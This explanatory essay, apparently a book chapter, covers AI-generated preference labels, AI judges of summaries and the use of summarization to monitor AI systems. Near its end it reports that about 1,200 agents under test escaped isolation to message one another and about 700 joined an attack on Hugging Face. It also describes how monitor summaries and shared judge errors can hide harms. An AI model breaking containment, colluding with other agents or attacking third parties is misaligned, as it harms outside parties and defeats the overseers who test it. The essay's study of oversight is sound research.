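Language models served as judges in many of the debate experiments, and developers also use them as raters during training. A model compares two outputs, developers train the reward model on its choices, and the rest of the method is the same as in 2020. This is appealing for long documents because OpenAI's raters needed over 12 hours to read a novel, while a model with a long enough context can process the whole book at once.

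### Labels from written principles

Anthropic introduced the idea of training on AI-generated preferences in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), where researchers trained a chat assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm. In the company's earlier work, human raters had rewarded evasive replies to awkward requests, so the assistant learned to say that it couldn't answer, sometimes for the rest of the conversation. With AI feedback, the researchers could correct this by editing a written instruction and rerunning the labeling model, instead of collecting new human labels.

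Training had two stages. First, a model criticized and rewrote its own harmful answers, and a fresh model learned to imitate the rewritten versions. Then the new model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts, most of them designed to provoke harmful replies. A separate feedback model read the conversation and both answers and chose between them according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, which the researchers called a constitution. One principle was to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers admitted that they had written the list in an ad hoc way and thought a larger group of people should redo it.

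A model supplied only the harmlessness labels. People judged which answer was more helpful in 135,296 other comparisons, and the reward model was trained on both sets.

Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained on AI-generated labels less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. But the test somewhat favored the AI labels, because Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer explained refusals to evasive ones, while the human labels came from a period when raters were rewarding evasiveness.

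AI labels didn't prevent over-optimization either. After too much training, the assistant answered most of the provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The 2020 summarizer, when over-optimized, had similarly ended its summaries with pleas for help.

### How a choice becomes a label

Judging a summary requires checking it against its source, whereas a person can usually tell whether a short reply is harmful just by reading it. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested AI labels on summarization in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They used the Reddit posts from the 2020 study and the pairs of summaries that OpenAI's raters had compared.

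Their labeling model was the largest version of PaLM 2, a family of Google language models. The prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, then gave the post and two numbered summaries. The model first wrote an explanation of which summary was better. The researchers then added the words "Preferred Summary=" and recorded the log-probabilities ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ that the model would continue with "1" or "2". This formula turns them into a preference for the first summary:

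$$P(1) = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}$$

Suppose summary A comes first, and the log-probabilities are −0.4 for "1" and −1.5 for "2". Raising e to each gives 0.67 and 0.22, so A gets 75% of the total. The researchers then swap the summaries and ask again. A is now number 2, and the log-probabilities of −0.6 for "1" and −1.0 for "2" give it only 40%. The model favored whichever summary came first, a tendency known as position bias. Averaging the two results gives A 58% and B 42%.

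This is called a soft label. In the 2020 loss, the preferred summary counts as a complete win. Here each summary counts in proportion to its share, where d is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B:

$$\text{loss} = -0.58 \log \sigma(d) - 0.42 \log \sigma(-d)$$

The loss is lowest when σ(d) is 58%, which happens when the difference d is about 0.32. If the label had been a complete win for A, the loss would have kept falling as d grew, and the reward model would have learned to be confident about a near tie.

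Bai and colleagues also found that soft labels, which record the feedback model's preference as a probability, worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. But when the model reasoned step by step first, it settled on an answer before giving its probabilities, which were then close to 0% or 100%. Limiting every label to between 40% and 60%, so that a 98% preference became 60%, gave better results.

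Averaging over both orders can cancel a constant bias toward one position, but it can't produce a preference if the model has none. The largest PaLM 2 picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, usually the first, and the smallest did so for 56%, almost always the second. For these pairs, as in the example, the label depends on how much more confident the model was in one order than in the other.

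### Matching human labels on Reddit posts

The largest model agreed with OpenAI's raters on 78.0% of comparisons, the medium-sized one on 73.8%, and the smallest on 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with the agreement rates of 73% to 77% among people in the 2020 study. That comparison favors the model because they had kept only pairs on which the human rater was highly confident, while the 2020 figures included close calls.

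They then trained one policy on the AI labels and another on the human ones. Both started from a small PaLM 2 model trained to imitate the posters' summaries. That model also served as the baseline, and people ranked the resulting summaries. The last column gives the estimated win rate for summaries of equal length.

| Comparison | Win rate | At equal length |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against baseline | 71% | 59% |
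| Human labels against baseline | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| AI labels from the smallest model against baseline | 68% | 59% |
| Direct scoring against baseline | 74% | 65% |
| Direct scoring against AI labels from the smallest model | 60% | 56% |

The difference between the two main policies, 71% versus 73%, wasn't statistically significant. Much of their advantage over the baseline came from length. Summaries averaged 164 characters for the policy trained on AI labels and 161 for the one trained on human labels, compared with 132 for the baseline, so the labeling model seems to have favored longer summaries about as much as the human raters did.

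The reward model trained on human labels predicted new human choices 79.3% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the one trained on AI labels. The policies also made different mistakes. The policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as giving the poster's age as 20. The policy trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the poster hadn't asked anything like that. OpenAI's smaller reward model had shown a similar bias toward "What should I do?" in 2020. However, human ratings of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference between the policies. Combining human and AI labels didn't help.

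The direct-scoring method does not use a reward model, so it avoids relying on one trained on older summaries. Instead, a language model rates each new summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the researchers weight each possible score by its probability. If the model assigns 50% to a score of 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 6, the summary gets 7.1, which they then rescale. This method exposes the policy to all of the labeling model's quirks. The scores came from the smallest PaLM 2, which had matched human preferences in only 62.7% of comparisons, so even a fairly poor judge can improve a summarizer that starts out worse.

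Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 at GPT-4's prices at the time, compared with $0.67 for a human label. The AI figure includes prompting the model twice, and the human figure excludes the cost of training raters. Both costs depend on the amount of text. At the same rates, a comparison that required reading a 100,000-word novel would cost about $220 with a human rater and $8 with a model, although GPT-4 couldn't yet process a whole novel.

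### What agreement with people can establish

The study shows that AI labels can replace human ones when people could have done the labeling themselves. The posts were short enough to read in full, so competent human judgments were available at every step to check the AI labels against.

Human raters may not be reliable judges of summaries of a novel, in which case agreement with them can be a misleading measure of an AI judge's accuracy. Suppose that raters who haven't read the book pick the better of two summaries 60% of the time. An AI judge that was always right would agree with them on 60% of comparisons. Another that made all the same mistakes as the raters would agree with them on 100% but be right on only 60%. Choosing the judge with the higher agreement would therefore select the less accurate one.

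Low agreement with human raters doesn't prove that an AI judge is bad. In a small study of summaries of legal arguments, *BriefMe* (2025), a set of tasks based on legal briefs, collected ratings of the ratings themselves. The AI judge's ratings received an average score of 4.6, while those of individual human assessors received averages between 2.4 and 4.2. The judge may have been more careful, but it also wrote a justification for each score, and fluent justifications may have raised its average.

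Many tests of AI judges still use short texts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) tested 17 judges on summaries of news articles far shorter than the models' limits. Judges can have trouble even with short texts. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which used short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews, some models marked too many errors and others too few. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, an AI judge rated five summarization systems for faithfulness and gave each between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5, while people gave them between 3.98 and 4.42. A policy trained on scores that are all nearly full marks would have almost nothing to learn from.

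### AI judges and long documents

Tests with longer sources have produced worse results, though these tests also have serious weaknesses. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document, a question and two answers to compare, and varied the document's length up to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Below 1,000 tokens, most models did well, and the best was right nearly every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, about eight pages, all four models in this test fell below 50% accuracy, and they didn't recover as the documents got longer. An 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as models nearly nine times its size.

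One large model scored 0% on one task at the greatest length, where guessing would score 50%, so some of these failures weren't just poor judgment. Tang and colleagues found that models often didn't follow the required answer format or wrote explanations that contradicted their verdicts.

They also tested whether judges could pick the better of two summaries, defined as the one with the higher ROUGE-L score. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 57.5% of the time, and the best judge they trained reached 68.5%. If ROUGE matched human preferences as poorly here as it had in 2020, a judge that always picked the summary people preferred might do no better than Gemini. The summary results therefore provide very little evidence about whether these judges can recognize a good summary.

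Tang and colleagues' training method shows how hard it is to get reliable labels for long documents. They didn't trust even strong models to judge answers against a whole document, so they picked out the relevant passages and had a model judge the answers using only those. Then they put the rest of the document back and trained a new judge to reach the same verdict from the full text. This works if the evidence is in a few passages that someone can find in advance. It would be much less useful for a novel in which resentment builds through small hints over many chapters.

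*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges' ratings of summaries with people's ratings, which are a better standard than ROUGE. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The judges reached 0.76 for fluency on news summaries and 1.0 for coverage on patents. Their performance on long documents was inconsistent, and some of their accuracy ratings there had almost no relation to people's.

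The judges were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the documents were probably shorter than the paper states. It gives the average length of its government reports as 27,631 words, but it also gives 3,756 words for the Reddit posts, which OpenAI had limited to 512 tokens. These figures are almost certainly character counts, which would make the government reports about 4,500 words long on average.

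A related problem is judging long outputs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collected expert judgments of research reports, surveys, stories and other texts that averaged about 9,250 tokens. With no help, GPT-4o-mini matched the experts 39% of the time, GPT-5.2 46% and GLM-5.1 61%. Guessing wouldn't necessarily score 50%, because judges also had to identify ties. Written criteria improved some models' agreement with the experts and reduced others'.

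Reference material, such as a correct answer or an expert's report, usually helped more. In one task, judges had to decide whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right answer. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 40% without a reference and 80% with one. References are useful for grading known problems, but someone supervising summaries of new books has none, and writing one would take the 13 hours that the AI judge was supposed to save.

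Several of the models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may do much better. Testing that would require reliable human judgments of long texts, which later studies have tried to collect by having people who had read whole books check individual claims.

### Mistakes that judges share

Taking a vote among several judges helped with the raters of 2020, but it can't correct a shortcut that most judges share, as many raters seem to have shared one in 2019.

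AI judges have shortcuts in common too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten judges. That sounds small, but it adds up. If n judges each give a score, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the average of their scores is only as reliable as the average of this many independent judges:

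$$n_{\text{independent}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding judges would never raise that number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. These figures are a rough guide, since Hossain and colleagues found that it also matters whether most judges share an error or only a small group does. Ignoring the correlation made one system look significantly better than another in up to 28% of their comparisons where a proper analysis found no such difference.

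Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem, because the most accurate judges had more errors in common than the rest, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had also found correlated errors across providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors. Its researchers couldn't explain why. Some of the "errors" may have been correct readings of the written criteria, if the human raters were following unwritten conventions.

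AI-generated labels are riskier when the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each judge model graded others by comparing their answers with its own. If both gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were incorrect.

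A policy and an AI judge that were both trained on text about the *Hunger Games* trilogy might both treat its characters as part of the prequel, as the 2021 model did, and the judge would miss the mistake. When the policy interprets a subtle scene more accurately than the judge, training would push the policy toward the judge's misinterpretation. Human raters who haven't read the book also make many mistakes, but there is less reason to expect their mistakes to match the policy's.

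### When the human label comes from a model

Using human labels as a check assumes that people wrote them. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They paid each worker a dollar to summarize the abstract of a medical paper, which took about four minutes. They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and recorded whether workers typed or pasted their text.

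"Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence" (2023) estimated that crowd workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries, depending on the classifier's threshold for labeling a summary as machine-written. Because there were only 46 summaries, the margins of error run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke data gave the estimate some support, since at the stricter threshold the classifier labeled all five summaries typed without pasting as human-written.

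*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on another platform, Prolific, also found that about a third of workers used language models when nobody told them not to. Telling workers directly not to use a model and showing them the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimated rate from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 workers whose speed or pasted text showed they had used a model, only 11 admitted using ChatGPT.

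The summaries that seemed to come from models kept 40.1% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31.2% for the others, but they were also much more alike. Using models this way may be fine if the goal is only to get good summaries. It is a serious problem when testing whether an AI judge agrees with people, because the "human" answers may come from a model similar to the judge, with similar errors.

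These workers wrote summaries rather than comparing them, so the rates may not apply to preference labels. The studies are also from 2023, and models and people's habits have changed since then. But a rater with a 12-hour novel to read would save much more time by asking a model than a worker with a four-minute abstract. A rater who pasted in two summaries and copied back a "1" or a "2" would also leave no text for a detector to examine.

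### What remains for people to do

Even with AI labels, people decide what the judge should reward. Bai and colleagues valued putting this into 16 principles because people can read and understand them, unlike tens of thousands of separate preferences. They also warned that automating supervision could make decisions harder to see. A principle such as "prefer the summary that covers what matters" is easy to read, but the judge still has to work out what matters in a particular book, and people can't tell from the principle whether it did.

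A person can also read the relevant passages and decide when two judges choose different summaries, or when one judge changes its answer after the summaries are reordered. This directs human time to labels that are probably unreliable, but it misses errors the judges share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, passing cases from one kind of judge to another brought only small gains.

To find shared errors, people also have to check a random sample of the labels on which the judges agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy, identify common mistakes and choose a voting method before applying it to new data. Such a check would take an afternoon or two for Reddit posts. If an auditor checked 100 comparisons, each about a different novel, the reading alone would take 1,200 hours. If the judge were right on 80 of those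 comparisons, its true accuracy could still plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%.

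## 2023 onward: models that read whole books, and the search for people who can judge them

In 2021, a GPT-3 model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so Wu and colleagues had to summarize novels in pieces. Two years later, Anthropic's Claude 2 could read 88,000 tokens of a book at once, and by 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could read a million. Fu, Conde and colleagues estimate in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) that even *The Count of Monte Cristo*, at about half a million words, takes up only about 600,000 tokens.

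Models no longer had to split a book into sections to summarize it, but a person still needed about 12 hours to read a novel. The rater's job got harder in one way, because a model that reads the whole book at once produces no section summaries to check the final one against.

### Scoring a summary without the book

In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) judged summaries only for coherence, so the evaluators didn't have to read the books. They bought 100 recent books, had GPT-4 summarize each one in two ways, and hired four experienced proofreaders. The proofreaders, who saw only the summaries, marked every confusing passage and wrote down the question it raised. This took about half an hour per summary and cost $3,000 in all.

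In one summary, "a mysterious man" introduces a character to something called Arrivalism, and the proofreader asked who the man was. Without the book, a reader can't tell whether the summary left out his identity or the novel doesn't reveal it either.

The researchers sorted the complaints into eight types and prompted GPT-4 to look for the same types. A summary's BooookScore is the percentage of its sentences in which GPT-4 finds nothing confusing. When people reviewed the complaints, they agreed with 78.2% of GPT-4's and 79.7% of the proofreaders'. So by 2023 a model was about as reliable as a person at the part of judging a summary that doesn't require the book, though the researchers didn't check how many problems either one missed.

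They then used the score to compare two ways of handling a book in pieces. In merging, the 2021 method without the training, the model summarizes each piece and combines the summaries. In updating, it keeps one running summary and revises it after each piece. When Claude 2 read 2,048 tokens at a time, merging scored 91.1 and updating 78.6. With 88,000-token pieces, merging scored 90.3 and updating 90.9.

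The average book had 190,000 tokens, so the longer pieces cut the number of steps from about 93 to three, leaving far fewer chances to garble a running summary. Merging already produced coherent summaries with small pieces and gained nothing from longer ones. The average book still didn't fit in one piece, so this isn't quite a test of reading a book whole.

Coherence is also the quality that long pieces were least likely to change. Claude 2's long-piece summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, left out the first generation and named the wrong woman as one character's mother. Neither mistake makes a sentence confusing, so neither would lower the score, and a clear summary of a different novel would score just as well. The score didn't match the proofreaders' preferences either. They preferred GPT-4's merged summaries for structure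 and logic, but in 83% of comparisons they found the updated ones more detailed, and some chose detail over coherence.

### People who had already read the book

The following year, several of the same researchers looked for judges who already knew the books. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) asked freelancers which new books they had already read for pleasure, and bought those. They wanted books from 2023 or 2024, too recent for the models to have seen in training, although the final list includes one from 2020 and one from 2022.

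Fourteen readers judged summaries of 26 books. Five models each summarized every book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 short claims. Each book's reader, who had a searchable copy, marked every claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and then commented on each summary as a whole. Readers spent about 11 hours on each book and were paid $200 for it, or $5,200 in total.

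Paying people to read the books first, at the same hourly rate, would have added about $220 per book and roughly doubled the bill. Using readers who had already read the books for their own reasons closes the effort gap at low cost. These readers could also judge coverage, which is much harder to check by looking things up. One summary claimed that a character called Patricia confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. To reject this claim, the reader had to know that the scene appears nowhere in the novel.

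The last two columns of the table give the share of summaries that readers criticized for leaving out something important or getting events in the wrong order.

| Model | Tokens read at a time | Faithful claims | Omissions | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 52.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 80.8% | 36.0% |
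| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 84.6% | 50.0% |
| Mixtral (openly available) | 2,048 | 68.7% | 65.4% | 61.5% |

GPT-4 Turbo read about fifty times as much text at once as GPT-4, yet its claims were no more accurate, and readers complained more often about omissions in its summaries. They are different models, so the comparison isn't clean, but a longer context didn't solve the problem by itself. Even Claude 3 Opus averaged about two claims per summary that the reader didn't accept as fully faithful. Only four or five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout (the paper gives both numbers).

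Kim and colleagues examined 205 of the false claims. Nearly 39% were about the state of a character or a relationship, and 32% were about events. About half could only be refuted indirectly, by reasoning from what the book does say. One summary claimed that a character stirs up tension with a servant at a palace. The reader replied that the encounter only shows one character being protective of another, and that no tension can be inferred from it.

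A weakness of the method is that it usually relies on one person's reading of each book. The researchers found a second reader for only two of the books. The two readers gave the same label to 91% of the claims they both judged, which is reassuring, but Kim and colleagues said that finding several people who had read the same new book was too difficult and costly to do for every book.

### How the first AI checkers did

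With readers' verdicts in hand, Kim and colleagues could test whether a model would have reached the same ones. They used 723 claims about seven of the shorter books, of which readers had marked 69 as false. A checker that approved everything would be right about 90% of the time, so they measured how well each checker found the false claims:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

P is the share of claims flagged by the checker that were actually false, and R is the share of false claims that it flagged. A checker that flagged 69 claims, 40 of them correctly, would have a P of 58%. If its R were also 58%, its F₁ would be 0.58. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the whole book in its context, had that score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the whole book and 0.25 with passages selected by a keyword search.

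Neither model caught any of the false claims in Claude 3 Opus's own summaries. There were very few such claims, so the misses may be due to chance, but they are also what one would expect if the summarizer and the checker misread the same scenes.

GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.26 when Kim and colleagues replaced the book with the quotations that readers had chosen as evidence. They found that these quotations often didn't contain enough context for someone who hadn't read the book. For one broad claim, a reader wrote, "I could recite the entire book." The missing context is a problem for any method in which the judge sees only quotations, including the debates about short stories, where much of the evidence fit into a sentence or a paragraph.

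Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, used the same recruiting method to build a harder test. Readers of 67 books, nearly all new, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, one true and one false, that differed as little as possible. An example on the website of the benchmark, NoCha, comes from the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. In the true claim, a character fails to work out what kind of portal a certain key opens, and in the false one she succeeds. She fails because the supposed key is actually the cure for a poison. A model that finds the scene with the key but misses that revelation could easily misjudge the claims.

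A model saw one claim at a time, with the whole book, and got credit only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o scored highest, at 55.8%, and every openly available model did worse than guessing. On average, the proprietary models got 59.8% of pairs right when a sentence or two from the book was enough to judge the claims, but 41.6% when they had to consider the whole book.

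Other readers of the same books checked a sample of single claims and agreed with 148 of 152 labels, or 97.4%. If their mistakes were independent, they would judge both claims correctly in about 95% of pairs, far more than any model did at the time.

### Texts that nobody has read

Researchers can recruit people who have already read a text only if it is the kind people read anyway. The 26 books in the 2024 study were mostly romances, fantasies and thrillers, and only one was nonfiction. A company can't advertise for people who have read its internal files, and for an archive of 50,000 emails, there may be nobody even inside the company who has read it.

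The writer of each email could say whether a summary of it is right. But even together, the writers can't say whether a summary of the archive left out the one exchange that mattered, because none of them has seen the rest. The 2021 rater who read about the torn glove had the same difficulty. Someone who reads the whole archive to judge its summary has done the work that the summary was supposed to save.

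When a text has only one author, that person is the best substitute judge of its summaries. *Reading Subtext* (2024) had nine writers supply 25 unpublished stories and judge models' summaries of them. No model could have seen the stories before, and nobody knows a story better than its writer. But the longest story had fewer than 9,900 tokens, and few archives have a single author who remembers everything in them. *STORYSUMM* (2024) used 32 little-known Reddit stories that are short enough for anyone to read.

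Researchers can also have a model write the claims instead of using readers. *CLIPPER* (2025) did this for 479 public-domain books, producing a true and a false version of each claim. The method is cheap enough to produce training data, and it would work on private files too. But the labels are only as accurate as the model's understanding of the text, which readers were supposed to check.

### AI checkers in 2026

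*LongNovel*, published in August 2026, provides the best recent evidence on how well AI models can check book-length summaries. It tested whether models, given a long stretch of text and a summary, could tell if the summary was seriously wrong. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries a model rejected and the share of sound ones it accepted, so guessing scores 0.5.

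| Checker | 16,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek's model didn't get worse with length, which is a change from 2024. But the test at 100,000 tokens used only 100 summaries, so the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.90. Taking a vote among the three models didn't help.

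Whether a result of 0.83 is as good as a reader's depends on how the researchers determined which summaries were wrong, which they did without people who had read the novels. For the Chinese books, annotators summarized sections of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, much like the leaf tasks of 2021 except that people wrote the summaries. Language models then planted errors in these summaries to create faulty ones. Models also wrote summaries that were meant to be accurate. Two models scored each of these, and a third made the final decision.

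Two people then checked 204 of the 600 test summaries, but they saw each faulty summary next to a sound one, which is easier than judging one summary alone. There is therefore no human score comparable to the models' scores. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. When the researchers trained a small model on errors made with the same recipes, its score at 100,000 tokens rose from 0.48 to 0.76, but some of the gain may come from learning what the recipes produce.

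AI judges are easy to compare with a human on short texts. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labeled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' verdicts, and the best AI judge disagreed with 10% to 14% of the labels, depending on the benchmark. The same check on novels would need people who had already read the books. The 2024 studies had such readers but tested models that are now out of date, while the 2026 study tested newer models without such readers. AI checkers have almost certainly improved, and stronger models are already available, but it is still unknown whether they match people who have read the book.

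The evidence on newer summarizers has a similar gap. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) gave book-length summaries faithfulness scores between 0.151 and 0.674, with GPT-4o scoring highest. These scores are much lower than the 69% to 91% that readers gave in 2024. But an automated framework produced the 2025 scores, so the difference could reflect either a stricter measure or worse summaries.

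To test for omissions, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 summarize 25 classics twice, once with the full text and once from memory, given only the title and author. The same two models then judged which summary was more complete. Having the text usually helped, but for *Ulysses*, *The Count of Monte Cristo* and a few others, the summary from memory won in at least some of the pairings of summarizer and judge. The researchers read samples of these summaries and generally agreed with the models' judgments. They also found that some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were unfinished.

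The judges in that study compared two summaries without seeing the book, so an invented subplot would have counted as extra detail. A model that writes a better summary without the book than with it has also learned from what the book's readers wrote about it, and private files have no such writing to learn from. *Attention Flows* (2026) had the same difficulty on a larger scale, with 150 novels and models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used human-written summaries as the standard and tested for memorization with a prompt that gave only the title and author.

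### Which errors have faded

In 2021, confusion about characters topped the raters' list of problems, followed by failure to pick out what mattered. Some of the other problems on the list had faded by 2024. The cloned model had kept repeating that *Dear Edward*'s hero was famous, but readers found none of the Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 summaries repetitive. Chang and colleagues had found spelling, grammar or wording problems in fewer than 1% of GPT-4's sentences.

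The bias toward the opening of a book seems to have reversed. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much space to the ending. Summaries still included facts from outside the story, but these often came from the last pages of the same file. Some models turned people in the acknowledgments into characters. One reader complained that a summary was all about the digital age, though the story wasn't set in the modern world. The only basis for that theme was a list of the author's social media accounts at the back of the book. Claude 3 Opus didn't make this kind of mistake, so the problem may not have lasted long.

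The two problems at the top of the 2021 list remained. Characters and their relationships were the largest source of false claims in 2024, and character mix-ups also accounted for about 13% of Claude 3 Opus's mistakes as a checker. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of summaries left out key events.

Omissions are also harder to track because the newer tests of checkers mostly don't include them. All eight kinds of error in *LongNovel* are false statements, such as a wrong name, a reversed cause or an invented event. A summary of *A Promised Land* could have none of these errors and still never mention that Obama became president.

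## 2024 onward: summaries as a tool for watching over AI systems

Records of what AI systems did can be too long for people to read in full. People send AI assistants millions of messages a day, and an agent that works on its own for days can leave a log far longer than a novel. Since 2024, researchers have used language models to summarize these records so that people can supervise the systems that produced them.

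In this use, a person reads a summary to judge the activity it describes, whereas raters in 2021 read summaries to judge the model that wrote them. A poor summary can hide an incident from the people who could act on it.

### Grouping conversations by topic

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its assistant, Claude. It works in four steps:

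1. A model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. A program converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each group and writes a title and description.
4. A model sorts the groups into broader categories, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen and open them to find thousands of narrower ones.

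In one published example, someone asked why their crew in a Roblox game wanted ranked matches only when the top crews were online. The conversation was placed in the group "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings". Two levels up, the category was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", which no longer mentions games.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. They assume an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation, 100 tokens per summary, and 100 conversations per group. Their estimate allows about 1,000 tokens of input for naming each group, enough for ten summaries. At that rate, nine in ten summaries would affect how the groups form but not how the model describes them.

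To check the first step, people compared 200 conversations with their summaries. They judged 93% of the summaries accurate for randomly chosen conversations and 98% for conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. They usually kept the more harmful requests, which is useful in a safety tool. In a separate test on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Synthetic chats may be tidier than real ones, though.

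Clio is best at finding patterns that no single conversation reveals. For example, it found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. In ordinary use, it also discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a small group. Anthropic's safety staff use a version that keeps small groups, but they treat its results as leads and don't ban anyone based on a group alone.

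### Summarizing the summaries

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Someone who asks it to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Each click looks harmless, so a classifier that scores interactions one at a time would probably miss the fraud.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's solution, which was adapted partly from earlier work on recursive summarization. A model first reduces each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens on what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report assigns a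 level of harm and cites representative interactions for a person to check.

The first level exists because the model could fit only one full interaction into its context at a time. The second level lets the model compare interactions, which is how it can spot a click farm.

The 2021 model wasn't told which details of a novel would matter, but this one gets a description of the harms to look for, with examples. That should help, just as giving the model the question in advance helped Wu and colleagues' summaries keep more of the answers. To catch harms that nobody has listed, Anthropic also tells the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. The model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically covered.

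Anthropic's staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the activity was harmful, counting those with minor faults. Reports on a user's overall activity were harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences. Reviewers read the report first, and if they agreed that it pointed to misuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues call these reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns" but give no figure. Their procedure is better at exposing false alarms than missed harms, because reviewers would have no reason to open the originals if a report made fraud look routine.

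### A record too long for its investigators

Anthropic's two systems mainly monitor how people use Claude. In the summer of 2026, investigators had to work out what AI agents had done with one another.

OpenAI meant to keep agents isolated while it tested their hacking skills, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by three people who spent six days at OpenAI. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

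The records included 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which came to over 70,000 separate messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were only one million tokens long, a person reading full-time at the pace of the 2021 raters would need more than 60 years to read them all.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators had it search every transcript for twelve kinds of behavior, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each stretch of text that fit in its context, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote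 documents for the investigators.

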